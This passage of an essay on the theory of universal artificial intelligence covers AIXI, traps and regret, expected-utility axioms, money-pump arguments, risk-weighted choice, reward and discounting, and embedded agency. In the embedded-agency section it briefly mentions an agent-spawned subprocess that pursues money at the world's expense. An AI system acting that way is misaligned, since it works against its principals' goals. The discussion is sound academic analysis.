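Traps remain a problem. If the two environments with a heaven button and a hell button are separate hypotheses, every policy has a regret of at least 1/2 under one of them, and learning cannot reduce it. If they form a single hypothesis, the best guarantee is 1/2, and a coin toss achieves it, so the coin toss has zero regret. Whether the coin toss counts as a failure or as ideal therefore depends on how the environments are grouped, and somebody has to choose the grouping.

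The approach is promising, but Kosoy has obtained regret bounds only for fairly simple settings, such as slot machines whose payoffs are known only to lie within certain limits, and not for anything as broad as the class of all computable environments. In 2023 Kosoy wrote that most of the work still lay ahead and listed traps among the open problems. An earlier result of Kosoy's, which Cohen and colleagues describe, instead uses a mentor to handle dangerous actions. In a Markov decision process with finitely many states, an agent has finite total regret if it takes only actions it has seen its mentor take in the same state and the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action.

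### The choices that come back

Even without a prior, somebody has to choose the class of environments, or the sets within it, for self-optimising policies, low total regret and infra-Bayesian learning. This choice need not be a matter of human taste, because whether a particular world has traps is a fact about that world. But a new agent can't safely check for traps, because checking may trap it. The assumption about traps has to come from elsewhere, such as the experience of ancestors or designers, and a theory that relies on it no longer covers every computable environment.

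Asymptotic optimality keeps the whole class of environments but does not specify when the agent must start doing well. Any agent that is asymptotically optimal under geometric discounting could be made to press left for the first billion cycles (about 32 years at one cycle per second) and then start afresh as if newly built. It would still meet the criterion, because what remains of its world is another computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter remark that in practice people usually care about more immediate behaviour. Excluding such an agent requires a deadline, and one that is reasonable for a long-lived agent is useless to a very short-lived one. A deadline that follows from the agent's own lifespan or goals is agent-relative, and one that engineers set to suit their customers is human-relative.

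The agent also needs a limit on the harm it may risk while learning. Asymptotic optimality sets no such limit, and a ban on all risk would leave most agents unable to act. Where the limit should lie depends partly on what counts as the agent. A species can learn about cliffs by losing some of its members, and a company can learn about a design by crashing a few prototypes, but a single animal cannot learn from a fall that kills it. Even an agent with a clear limit has to judge which experiments are likely to be fatal before trying them. A mentor can make that judgement for it. Otherwise the agent has to rely on its initial beliefs about which dangers are plausible, and a prior represents those beliefs.

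## Whether maximising expected utility is only a human standard

Two reasoners who share a prior may still choose differently, because a prior supplies only probabilities. AIXI averages over environments, but another reasoner might give extra weight to bad outcomes or decline to rank some outcomes. Economists and philosophers have long argued that consistency alone rules out such alternatives. If they are right, maximising expected utility is a standard for non-human reasoners as well as for people.

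### The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

The classic argument comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. It starts from an agent's preferences between lotteries, where a lottery gives each possible outcome some probability. Write $A \succsim B$ if the agent likes $A$ at least as much as $B$, and $pA + (1-p)C$ for the lottery that yields $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise. The axioms cover all lotteries $A$, $B$ and $C$:

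- Completeness: $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$. If both hold, the agent is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$.
- Independence: for every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $A \succsim B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$.
- Continuity: if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, then some $p$ makes the agent indifferent between $B$ and $pA + (1-p)C$.

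Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function $u$ gives each outcome $o$ a number such that

$$A \succsim B \iff \sum_o P_A(o)\,u(o) \ \ge\ \sum_o P_B(o)\,u(o),$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of $o$ in lottery $A$. The zero and the unit of $u$ are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, and the agent is indifferent between $B$ and a 70% chance of the best outcome (with the worst otherwise), then $B$ has utility 0.7.

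The theorem puts no limit on what the agent wants. An agent that cares only about the number of pebbles on a beach can satisfy the axioms. So even if the axioms apply to every reasoner, they constrain only the form of its choices, and its goal still depends on the agent.

The theorem also doesn't give a reason to accept the axioms, and people often break independence. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes someone who prefers \$1 million for sure to a one-in-two chance of \$3 million, because they don't want to risk getting nothing. The same person prefers a one-in-three chance of \$3 million to a two-in-three chance of \$1 million, because now they may get nothing either way. The second pair of lotteries is the first pair with every chance of winning multiplied by 2/3, so independence requires the same preference in both cases. This person's choices therefore can't maximise the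 expected value of any utility function.

### From rewards to probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given and derived utilities. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, did the reverse, taking rewards as given and deriving probabilities. Their agent considers contracts. A contract $x = (x_1, \dots, x_m)$ pays the reward $x_i$ if event $i$ happens, and a negative $x_i$ is a loss. They call the agent rational if it meets four conditions:

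1. It finds every contract acceptable, rejectable or both.
2. It accepts $x$ exactly when it would reject $-x$, the same contract seen from the other side.
3. If it accepts $x$ and $y$, it also accepts any sum of non-negative multiples of them, such as $3x + 2y$.
4. It accepts any contract that cannot lose, and it does not accept one that loses whatever happens.

Any such agent acts as if it had a probability $p_i$ for each event. It accepts a contract if $\sum_i p_i x_i$ is positive and rejects it if the sum is negative. For example, suppose a contract pays 1 if the slot machine is Lefty and costs $k$ if it is Righty. If the agent's break-even point is $k = 4$, its probability for Lefty is 0.8, since $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 4 = 0$.

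Sunehag and Hutter extend the result to agents that act. They treat a policy as a contract worth $V_\nu^\pi$ if the true environment is $\nu$. Under a further condition about infinite lists of environments, a rational agent has a weight $w_\nu$ for each environment and picks the policy with the highest $\sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi$. AIXI is the case in which these weights form a universal prior. The axioms don't require giving more weight to environments with shorter programs, so the choice of prior remains open.

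The conditions also assume much of what a sceptic would question. The third implies that an agent willing to stake one unit of reward on a bet is willing to stake a million units on the same terms. An animal that would risk one nut but not its whole winter store violates this condition, unless "reward" already measures how much each nut matters to it. A cautious agent would reject the condition, so the derivation can't show that such an agent should maximise expected reward.

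The first condition is also demanding. Sunehag and Hutter point out that an agent with only one task may not need probabilities. If two pizza companies charge the same for equally good pizza, a customer can choose between them just by believing that one is on time more often. Probabilities follow only for an agent that has an opinion on every possible contract.

Even then, the agent's choices do not reveal its probabilities and its aims separately. Suppose the best policy in one environment earns a reward of 1 and the best policy in another earns 0.1. An agent that considers the two environments equally likely and maximises expected reward makes the same initial choice as one that considers the first ten times as likely and maximises the expected share of the attainable reward. Sunehag and Hutter show that adjusting the probabilities can always make the two rules agree at the start, but that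 the rules diverge once the agents update their beliefs.

### The argument from exploitation

To defend the axioms themselves, philosophers usually argue that an agent who breaks them can be led through a series of trades to a certain loss. Gustafsson's version of this "money pump" has three premises:

1. In some possible situation, an otherwise rational agent that breaks the axiom would pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew beforehand which offers it would get.
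2. Knowingly paying for what one could have kept for free is irrational.
3. If preferences force an agent to be irrational in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, however unlikely the agent is to meet an exploiter.

The simplest preferences to exploit are ones that form a cycle. Suppose you can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, so in each case you prefer the one with less sugar. But you can taste the difference between one lump and three, and you prefer three. You therefore prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. If you start with one lump, somebody can offer you three lumps in exchange, then two in exchange for the three, and finally one in exchange for the two plus a penny. You would accept each trade and end up with the coffee you started with and a penny less.

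That version works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. If you know all the offers, you will accept the three lumps and refuse the next trade, because you can foresee the result. Gustafsson therefore uses a different series. You have one lump, and the exploiter first offers to leave you alone for a penny. If you refuse, you can swap your coffee for one with two lumps. If you refuse that too, you can swap it for one with three.

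You can work out what to do by reasoning backwards from the last offer, where you would take three lumps over one. At the second offer, refusing would leave you with three lumps, so you would take two. At the first offer, refusing would leave you with two lumps, and you would rather pay a penny to have one. So you pay the penny, although you could have kept the same coffee for free by refusing every offer.

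Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic pump covers only cycles of strict preference and not other failures of transitivity. Somebody who cares only about taste is indifferent between one lump and two and between two and three, but still prefers three to one. Gustafsson turns these preferences into a cycle by offering gambles on three possible events:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
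|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Gamble 2 | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |
| Gamble 3 | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |

Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 if event 3 happens and just as good otherwise, so it is better overall. By the same reasoning, gamble 2 is better than gamble 3, and gamble 3 is better than gamble 1. This ranking is circular, so the money pump described earlier also works on the gambles.

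People who violate independence can also be money-pumped. For example, someone might prefer \$1 million for sure to a one-in-two chance of \$3 million, but prefer a one-in-three chance of \$3 million to a two-in-three chance of \$1 million. Suppose they hold a ticket that gives them a two-in-three chance of getting through a first draw, after which a coin toss decides whether they win \$3 million. An exploiter offers to let them swap the coin toss for \$1 million if they get through the first draw. They know they would accept, which turns the ticket into a two-in-three chance of \$1 million. They like that less than the original ticket's one-in-three chance of \$3 million, so they pay \$100 now to have the offer withdrawn. They could have saved the \$100 by ignoring the offer.

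Against agents that violate continuity, Gustafsson has only what he calls almost a money pump. One such agent prefers two candy bars to one but won't accept even the smallest risk of sudden death for the second bar. It will pay the same price to eliminate a one-in-a-trillion risk of death as to eliminate a risk a trillion times smaller. That may be fanatical, but the agent does get a lower risk of death for its money. Preferences can also be orderly without continuity. In 1953 Melvin Hausner showed that one can represent such preferences by several numbers instead of one, for instance with survival first and food second.

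### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is harder to defend. A forager might need food and water but have no exchange rate between them. It would prefer one bundle to another only if the first had at least as much of both and more of one. It would prefer 5 units of food and 1 of water ($A^+$) to 4 of food and 1 of water ($A$), but it couldn't compare either with 1 of food and 5 of water ($B$).

The forager has a gap in its preferences rather than being indifferent between $A$ and $B$. An agent indifferent between them would prefer $B$ with an extra drop of water to $A$, but the forager can't rank $A$ against the improved $B$ either. A committee that acts only when its members are unanimous has the same kind of gaps.

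The gap seems to expose the forager to a loss. If it holds $A^+$ and somebody offers $B$, it may accept, because it can't compare the two. It may then trade $B$ for $A$, since it can't compare those either. It would end up with one unit of food less than it started with and nothing in return.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that agents like this can protect themselves by never settling on an option worse than one they have already turned down. The forager turned down $A^+$ by trading it for $B$, so it refuses $A$ and keeps $B$, which is no worse than what it started with. It never has to act against a preference, because it did not prefer $A$ to $B$.

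Thornley disputes a claim common in discussions of AI, that certain theorems show that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose strategies worse than others available to it. He says no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that satisfying their axioms is equivalent to being representable as maximising expected utility, which does not mean that breaking the axioms leads to losses. A commenter on the essay objected that the theorems are real and relevant to coherence, that completeness seems reasonable, and that Thornley should describe a highly intelligent and useful system without it. The first objection is mostly about terminology. Asking for an example is fair, but a counterexample to a claim about all possible agents need not be a useful machine.

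Thornley's rule prevents losses but not missed gains. If the forager holds $A$ and will be offered $B$ for $A$, then $A^+$ for $B$, it may arbitrarily refuse the first trade and end up with $A$, although making both trades would have brought it $A^+$. A stronger rule compares whole sequences of trades and excludes any whose result is worse than that of another available sequence. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen gave a formal rule of this kind and proved that agents with incomplete preferences can follow it without choosing a plan worse than another available to them.

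Gustafsson accepts that the two-trade example is a poor way to exploit anybody, since the forager may keep $B$. He thinks a rational agent would see the danger and refuse the first trade. But he also describes a series of offers in which this caution works against the agent. The forager starts with (5, 1) in food and water and gets up to four offers. The series ends if it accepts one.

| Offer | Bundle if the forager accepts |
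|---|---|
| First | 4 food, 1 water |
| Second | 3 food, 1 water |
| Third | 1 food, 5 water |
| Fourth | 1 food, 4 water |

At the fourth offer, the forager might accept or refuse, because it can't compare (1, 4) with (5, 1). Refusing the third offer therefore risks (1, 4), which is worse than (1, 5), and can't lead to anything better than (1, 5), so a cautious forager would accept it. At the second offer, it chooses between (3, 1) and (1, 5) and might take either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks (3, 1), which is worse than (4, 1), and can't lead to anything it prefers to (4, 1). So it accepts the first offer and loses a unit of food it could have kept.

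A forager that follows Thornley's rule would never take (1, 4) after refusing (1, 5), or (3, 1) after refusing (4, 1). It can therefore safely refuse the first two offers, and it will end up with (5, 1) or (1, 5).

Gustafsson replies that the rule has no rational basis. He holds that only the options still open should affect a choice, a principle he calls decision-tree separability. When the forager considers the fourth offer, (1, 5) is no longer available, so on his view its earlier availability shouldn't affect the choice. If the forager doesn't prefer (5, 1) to (1, 4), Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in taking (1, 4).

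He may be right that taking (1, 4) at that point isn't irrational, but rationality doesn't require it either. The forager needs some way to choose between bundles that its preferences don't rank. It could toss a coin, but it could equally use its memory, which would also prevent losses. The risk of exploitation therefore gives an agent with gaps in its preferences a reason to remember what it has refused, but not to close the gaps.

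### Caring about risk

Agents that break independence have a more radical alternative. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), argues that a rational agent may care about how good and bad outcomes are spread out as well as about their average. In her theory, a gamble that yields utility $u_1$ with probability $p$ and a lower utility $u_0$ otherwise has the value

$$u_0 + r(p)\,(u_1 - u_0).$$

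The agent is sure of at least $u_0$, and the function $r$ determines how much weight it gives to a probability $p$ of doing better. If $r(p) = p$, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If $r(p)$ is smaller than $p$, the agent is cautious.

Suppose that $r(p) = p/(2-p)$, so a chance of 1/2 counts as 1/3. Suppose also that \$0, \$1 million and \$3 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2.8. The person who broke independence then has a consistent set of values.

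| Prospect | Expected utility | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| \$1 million for sure | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 chance of \$3 million | 1.40 | 0.93 |
| 2/3 chance of \$1 million | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1/3 chance of \$3 million | 0.93 | 0.56 |

In the right-hand column, the sure million ranks above the one-in-two chance of \$3 million, and the one-in-three chance of \$3 million ranks above the two-in-three chance of \$1 million. Averaging would rank the \$3 million gamble higher both times.

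A common defence of averaging is that it yields more in the long run. Over 1,000 independent coin tosses that each pay 3 units or nothing, the total will almost certainly be between 1,350 and 1,650, well above the 1,000 units from taking a sure 1 unit each time. A risk-weighting agent that looks at the series as a whole would also choose the tosses, because the series has very little risk. The defence does not apply to choices that an agent makes only once, such as the button that leads to heaven or hell forever.

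The money pump against independence still works on an agent that weights risk in this way and reconsiders at every step. Such an agent can avoid the loss by choosing a plan at the start and carrying it out, which philosophers call resolute choice. The ticket holder would plan to refuse the \$1 million offer and would do so after the first draw, even though by then they would rather accept.

Gustafsson objects to it on several grounds. He holds that choosing against what one prefers at that moment, all things considered, is irrational. If the holder changes their preferences to fit the plan, they concede that something was wrong with the old ones. If they make themselves unable to accept the offer, they use an option that was not part of the original problem, and the exploiter could charge for it.

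These objections are strong against an agent that considers each offer afresh, but weaker against one that carries out a policy, as AIXI does. If evolution or an engineer installs the whole policy at once, the agent makes no later choice in which it could act against its preferences. The policy may be optimal by a risk-weighted standard, in which case no series of trades can make it worse by that standard than any other policy available at the start.

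### Which agents the argument binds

Cyclic preferences are the hardest violation to excuse. An agent that prefers one lump of sugar to two, two to three and three to one has no best option among the three, whether it chooses step by step or picks a whole plan. Any agent, human or alien, that has to choose from several options at once needs some way to break the cycle.

The rest of the case depends on the kind of agent. An agent must satisfy independence if it reconsiders at every step and cares only about what lies ahead. It must satisfy completeness only if it also ignores earlier offers when choosing between options it doesn't rank. These conditions have nothing to do with being human, so maximising expected utility isn't a human standard in the way that a ban on eating with one's fingers is. But a reasoner that doesn't meet the conditions for an axiom need not lose anything by its own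 standards when it violates that axiom.

Gustafsson's third premise raises another difficulty for a theory of universal agents. He condemns preferences that lead to a loss in even one possible situation, because he thinks rationality should not depend on luck. But almost any habit, even refusing to trade in circles, leads to a loss in some computable environment, which is also why every policy is Pareto optimal. A money pump avoids this problem by assuming that the agent knows exactly which offers are coming. It can therefore test whether preferences are coherent, but it cannot show that a policy does well across unknown environments unless those environments are weighted.

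In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) considers using the argument to predict how advanced AI will behave. According to Harris's summary of the paper, the prediction depends on three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation requires maximising expected utility, and that the behaviour of expected-utility maximisers is predictable. Bales rejects all three. Whether existing systems come close to satisfying the axioms is an empirical question.

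### Why a sum of rewards?

When an agent maximises expected utility, that utility can depend on anything in its history, such as whether its life improved or whether it kept a promise. AIXI's utility is only a discounted sum of rewards. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. If he is right, defining utility as a sum of rewards doesn't really restrict the goals an agent can have.

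Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They start from preferences between lotteries over finite histories. If these satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, every history $h$ has a utility $u(h)$, and one can simply define the reward for each step $t$ as the change it makes:

$$r(t; h) = u(ht) - u(h).$$

Here $ht$ is the history $h$ followed by the step $t$. The rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. But each reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

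Researchers usually want a reward that depends only on the latest step. For that, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Take any two histories and put the same step $t$ in front of both. The axiom requires the difference in how much the agent likes them to shrink by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, which may depend on $t$ but not on the histories. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward $r$ for single steps such that

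$$u(th) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

An animal that likes variety breaks the fifth axiom. It prefers nuts after berries and berries after nuts, so changing the first food reverses its preference for the next. A positive factor can't reverse a preference, and a factor of 0 would make the animal indifferent, so no reward for the current food alone can express what it wants. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already found tasks that no reward of this kind can express, and gave efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward whenever one exists.

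This is easy to fix by letting the reward also depend on the previous meal. AIXI doesn't need the fix, because rewards in its environments can depend on the whole history and so can favour variety. For an agent that already maximises the expected utility of its history, using a sum of rewards is therefore mostly a notational convention.

Some goals can't be expressed this way because they break the original axioms. Bowling and colleagues give the example of maximising one quantity while keeping the average of another above a limit. Suppose an agent wants as much food as possible, provided that its expected change in water isn't negative. Option $A$ brings 1 unit of food and no change in water, and option $B$ brings 3 units of food but uses up 1 unit of water. The agent must choose $A$. Suppose each option is then mixed half and half with an option $C$ that brings no food and 1 unit of water.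 The mixture with $A$ has an expected 0.5 units of food, while the mixture with $B$ has 1.5 and an expected change in water of exactly 0. The agent now prefers the mixture with $B$, which violates independence. A designer who wants to impose such a limit can't in general replace it with a single reward.

### Why this discount?

In Bowling and colleagues' theorem, the agent's preferences determine the discount factor $\gamma(t)$. It may be 1, in which case the agent doesn't care about delay, and it may differ from one step to another. They credit Silviu Pitis with the argument that a fixed discount can't express all the preferences one might consider rational.

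Consistency rules out some ways of discounting future rewards. Suppose an agent divides the value of a reward by one plus the delay in days, and has to choose between 6 units on day 10 and 10 units on day 12. On day 0 these are worth $6/11 \approx 0.55$ and $10/13 \approx 0.77$, so it plans to wait for the larger reward. On day 10 they are worth $6$ and $10/3 \approx 3.33$, so it takes the smaller one. Someone could exploit this change by charging the agent on day 0 to hold it to its plan.

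A geometric discount never causes such reversals, because each extra day reduces the value by the same factor. A schedule that gives each date a permanent weight, such as $1/t^2$ with $t$ counted from the agent's first cycle, also avoids them, because the relative weight of day 10 and day 12 never changes. Consistency therefore doesn't determine the discount's shape or rate. An agent can care equally about every date, or mainly about tomorrow, without making a mistake. The discount is agent-relative if it reflects the agent's own concern for the future, and human-relative if a designer chose a factor of 0.95 because it worked well in earlier programs.

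### When the probabilities do not add up

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) let AIXI maximise almost any utility function over histories instead of a sum of rewards. The one restriction is that events in the very distant future must make little difference to the utility. Without this restriction, a best policy may not exist. In their example, an agent can press a button once and receives $1 - 1/t$ for pressing it in cycle $t$, with no discounting. Pressing in cycle 10 gives 0.9 and in cycle 100 gives 0.99, so waiting another cycle is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

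More general utilities also reveal an ambiguity in AIXI's beliefs. Some of the programs in its mixture produce a few percepts and then run forever without producing another, and no algorithm can identify and remove all of them. So after some histories, the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to less than 1, and someone must choose how to interpret the missing probability.

Researchers have usually read the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies and receives no further reward. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it could equally well represent ignorance, with the program making no prediction about what comes next. The agent then considers every way of distributing the missing probability over possible futures and, in the version they study, judges a policy by how well it does under the worst distribution.

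One of their examples shows that this matters. A safe action always pays 1. A risky action pays 2, but each time the agent takes it, half of the remaining probability goes missing. The reward in cycle $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, so the weights add up to 1. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, the agent collects the risky reward of cycle $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, and always choosing the risky action is worth

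$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\times 2^{-t}\times 2 = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

If it means ignorance, and every possible reward is either 1 or 2, the worst that can happen is a reward of 1 in each cycle about which the program is silent. The risky policy is then worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\left(2^{-t}\times 2 + (1-2^{-t})\times 1\right) = \tfrac{4}{3}.$$

A third approach, which goes back to Solomonoff, ignores the missing probability and scales up the rest to sum to 1. It gives the risky policy a value of 2 when applied to this environment alone.

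| Meaning of the missing probability | Safe policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, judged by the worst case | 1 | 4/3 |
| Nothing, with the rest scaled up to 1 | 1 | 2 |

The agent should avoid the risk on the first reading and take it on the other two, even though its goal and its program for the environment are the same in all three. The first two readings agree if the lowest possible reward is 0, because the worst possible future then gives zero reward, as death does. This helps explain why the ambiguity attracted little attention while rewards ranged from 0 to 1.

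Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They also grant that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism.

Reading it as death also makes the zero of the reward scale important, although the zero is arbitrary in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. If we subtract 3 from both rewards in the example, the safe action gives a reward of −2 and the risky one −1. The safe policy is then worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent prefers the policy that will probably kill it soon. The subtraction doesn't change how the two actions compare while the agent is alive, but it makes death, still worth 0, the best outcome available. An agent's preferences about its own end could settle where death belongs on the scale, but if it has none, whoever writes down the rewards makes that decision, perhaps without noticing.

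## The agent's boundary and its limited computation

AIXI has two advantages that no real reasoner has. It can compute for as long as it needs between percepts, and it exists outside the world it acts on, so nothing in that world can damage, copy or inspect it. Removing either advantage changes what "optimal" means, even for reasoners with the same prior, goal and rule for weighing outcomes.

### From the best action to the best program

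In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) compare four standards of rationality. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed. AIXI meets this standard relative to its prior. A physical agent can't meet it except in trivial environments, because the environment changes while the agent works out the best action.

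Calculative rationality requires only that the agent eventually arrive at the action that was right when it started thinking. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end meets this standard, but it may take $10^{50}$ times too long to move. Metalevel rationality, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1971, requires the agent to choose the best combination of thinking and acting. But deciding what to think about also takes computation, and it is often harder than the original problem.

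Russell and Subramanian prefer bounded optimality, which compares whole programs instead of actions or trains of thought. Let $M$ be a machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs it can run, and $p(E)$ the probability of environment $E$. A bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}\ \sum_{E} p(E)\,V(l,M,E),$$

where $V(l,M,E)$ is the utility that results when $M$ runs program $l$ in $E$. The formula needs no separate charge for thinking, because a slow program gets worse results.

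A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be the best. Russell and Subramanian's example is a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory that plays tournament chess against grandmasters. It can hold about $2^{67{,}000{,}000}$ programs, and nobody knows which scores highest.

The definition still contains a prior and a goal. Whoever judges the program supplies both, and the program need not represent either. If the environments are all the computable ones and $p$ is a universal prior, the bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest Legg-Hutter intelligence among those that $M$ can run. Which program is optimal then depends on both the reference machine, which sets the prior's weights, and $M$, the physical machine that runs the program.

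### How a faster machine changes the answer

Suppose a mail-sorting machine has three procedures for reading an address. The run times and qualities below come from Russell and Subramanian. A procedure's quality is the expected reward from acting on its output. A second, fast machine runs each procedure in half the time. The deadline is either fixed at six seconds or equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds.

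| Procedure | Slow machine, fixed deadline | Fast machine, fixed deadline | Slow machine, random deadline | Fast machine, random deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick (2 seconds, quality 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.180 |
| Medium (5 seconds, quality 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| Thorough (7 seconds, quality 0.7) | 0 | 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.455 |

With a random deadline, a procedure's value is its quality multiplied by its chance of finishing in time. Whichever kind of deadline applies, the medium procedure is best on the slow machine and the thorough one is best on the fast machine. Running several procedures in a row does no better in this example. The letters, the goal and the probabilities are the same on both machines, so the best procedure changes only because of the hardware.

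In other cases a sequence does help, because a rough answer is ready if the deadline comes early. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter with 40 neural networks of different speeds to choose from. At six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks performed about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power.

Since small changes in hardware can change the best program, they also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. In its average-case version, a program $l$ passes on machine $M$ if there is some factor $k$ such that, for every rival program $l'$,

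$$V(l,kM,\mathbf{E}) \ge V(l',M,\mathbf{E}).$$

Here $kM$ is the same machine running $k$ times as fast, and $\mathbf{E}$ is the whole class of environments. A worst-case version makes the same comparison for all sufficiently complex environments. Similarly, computer scientists often compare sorting methods by how running time grows with the length of the list, ignoring constant factors.

With the six-second deadline, the thorough procedure passes on the slow machine because it would finish and earn 0.7 on a machine 7/6 times as fast. The quick procedure fails because extra speed can't raise its score above 0.2. The medium procedure passes on the slow machine but fails on the fast one, where the thorough procedure earns 0.7 and the medium one can't exceed 0.5 at any speed. Under this standard, a program can pass despite being slow, but not despite giving poor answers, and in a case this small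 the result still depends on the machine.

Russell and Subramanian build a fairly general program that doesn't need to know the deadline in advance, as long as a signal announces it. The program runs the best procedure for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, then four, and keeps doubling. For a deadline of $t$ seconds, the first slot at least $t$ seconds long is shorter than $2t$, and all the earlier slots together are shorter than that slot, so the program finishes it in less than $4t$. On a machine four times as fast, the program therefore does at least as well as any program designed for a particular deadline. Whether a factor of four is negligible depends on the agent, since an animal that takes four times as long to notice a predator may not survive.

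### Is hardware a human choice?

A human and an alien who agreed on the machine, the environments, their probabilities and the utility function would have to agree on the best program. Dependence on hardware is less troubling than dependence on the reference machine, because a computer or a nervous system has a definite speed and memory whether or not anybody describes it, while nothing in the world seems to determine which reference machine to use. The best program for an octopus differs from the best program for a human partly because their bodies differ, so this kind of optimality is relative to the agent but not to humans in particular.

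The best program for a machine depends on what counts as the machine, and people have to decide that. Russell and Subramanian treat the machine as a fixed interpreter and let only the program vary. That suits a computer, but learning changes the connections in a brain that do the computing, so a habit could count as software or as hardware. The best program for a person might mean the best use of an adult brain as it is, or the best way to wire the same number of neurons from birth. We can't tell from the physical facts alone which standard to apply, but we might be able to tell from the purpose of the comparison. For example, a teacher has to take the pupil's brain as it is, while natural selection could alter the wiring too.

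### An agent inside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the boundary problem with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold every possible game in his head without having to think about himself. Emmy acts in real life. She is part of the world she wants to change, smaller than that world and made of the same material. AIXI models an agent like Alexei. The paper calls such agents dualistic, after the view that mind and matter are separate.

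Emmy is too small to store even one complete description of a world that contains her, so the true environment isn't among her hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism tries to address this difficulty. AIXI has a similar problem when its environment contains another AIXI. No computer can run AIXI, so that environment isn't one of the computable environments it considers.

Emmy can also change her own program or build a successor, so an account of optimal behaviour for her has to cover which changes would preserve her goals. She may even create subprocesses that work against those goals. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent that wants to save the world starts a subprocess to make money, and the subprocess pursues money at the world's expense.

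Picking the best action means comparing what would happen after each one, which is difficult for an agent that knows its own program, because it may be able to prove which action it will take. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a choice between a \$5 bill and a \$10 bill. The agent searches for a proof of statements such as "if I take the \$5 I get \$5, and if I take the \$10 I get \$0". If it finds one, it takes the bill with the higher proven payoff. Otherwise it takes the \$10.

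Suppose a proof of that statement exists. The agent will find it and take the \$5. The first half of the statement is then true, and so is the second half, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and the agent's reasoning system can prove this. By Martin Löb's theorem, any system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement. The proof therefore exists, and an agent that searches long enough takes the \$5.

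Giving the agent some doubt about its own behaviour often doesn't help. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always goes left and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly because it would be malfunctioning, so it keeps going left.

This problem doesn't arise for AIXI, because its formulas give every action a value in every environment, including actions it won't take. An embedded agent needs a rule for what would happen if it acted differently, and different rules favour different actions. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two identical programs each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If each program treats the other's choice as fixed, defecting is better whatever the other does. If each treats the two choices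 as necessarily the same, it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. Which comparison is right depends on whether the agent's own action includes what its copy does, and the payoffs don't determine that.

### Decisions, policies and designs

Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author on missing probability, argues in *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory* that asking what is "best" can mean asking several different questions. One is which action is best, treating the agent as separate from the rest of the world. Another is which policy is best if others may know or predict it. A third is which physical agent would be best to build.

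In Newcomb's problem, the best action differs from the best policy. A reliable predictor offers the agent two boxes. One holds \$1,000, and the other holds \$1 million if the predictor expected the agent to leave the \$1,000 behind, and nothing otherwise. Once the predictor has set up the boxes, the best action is to take both, because that always yields \$1,000 more than taking only the second. But the best policy is to take only the second box, because the predictor rewards agents with that policy. If the predictor inspects circuits instead of policies, it may treat two agents differently even if they would always make the same choices, so the best design depends on which circuits it rewards.

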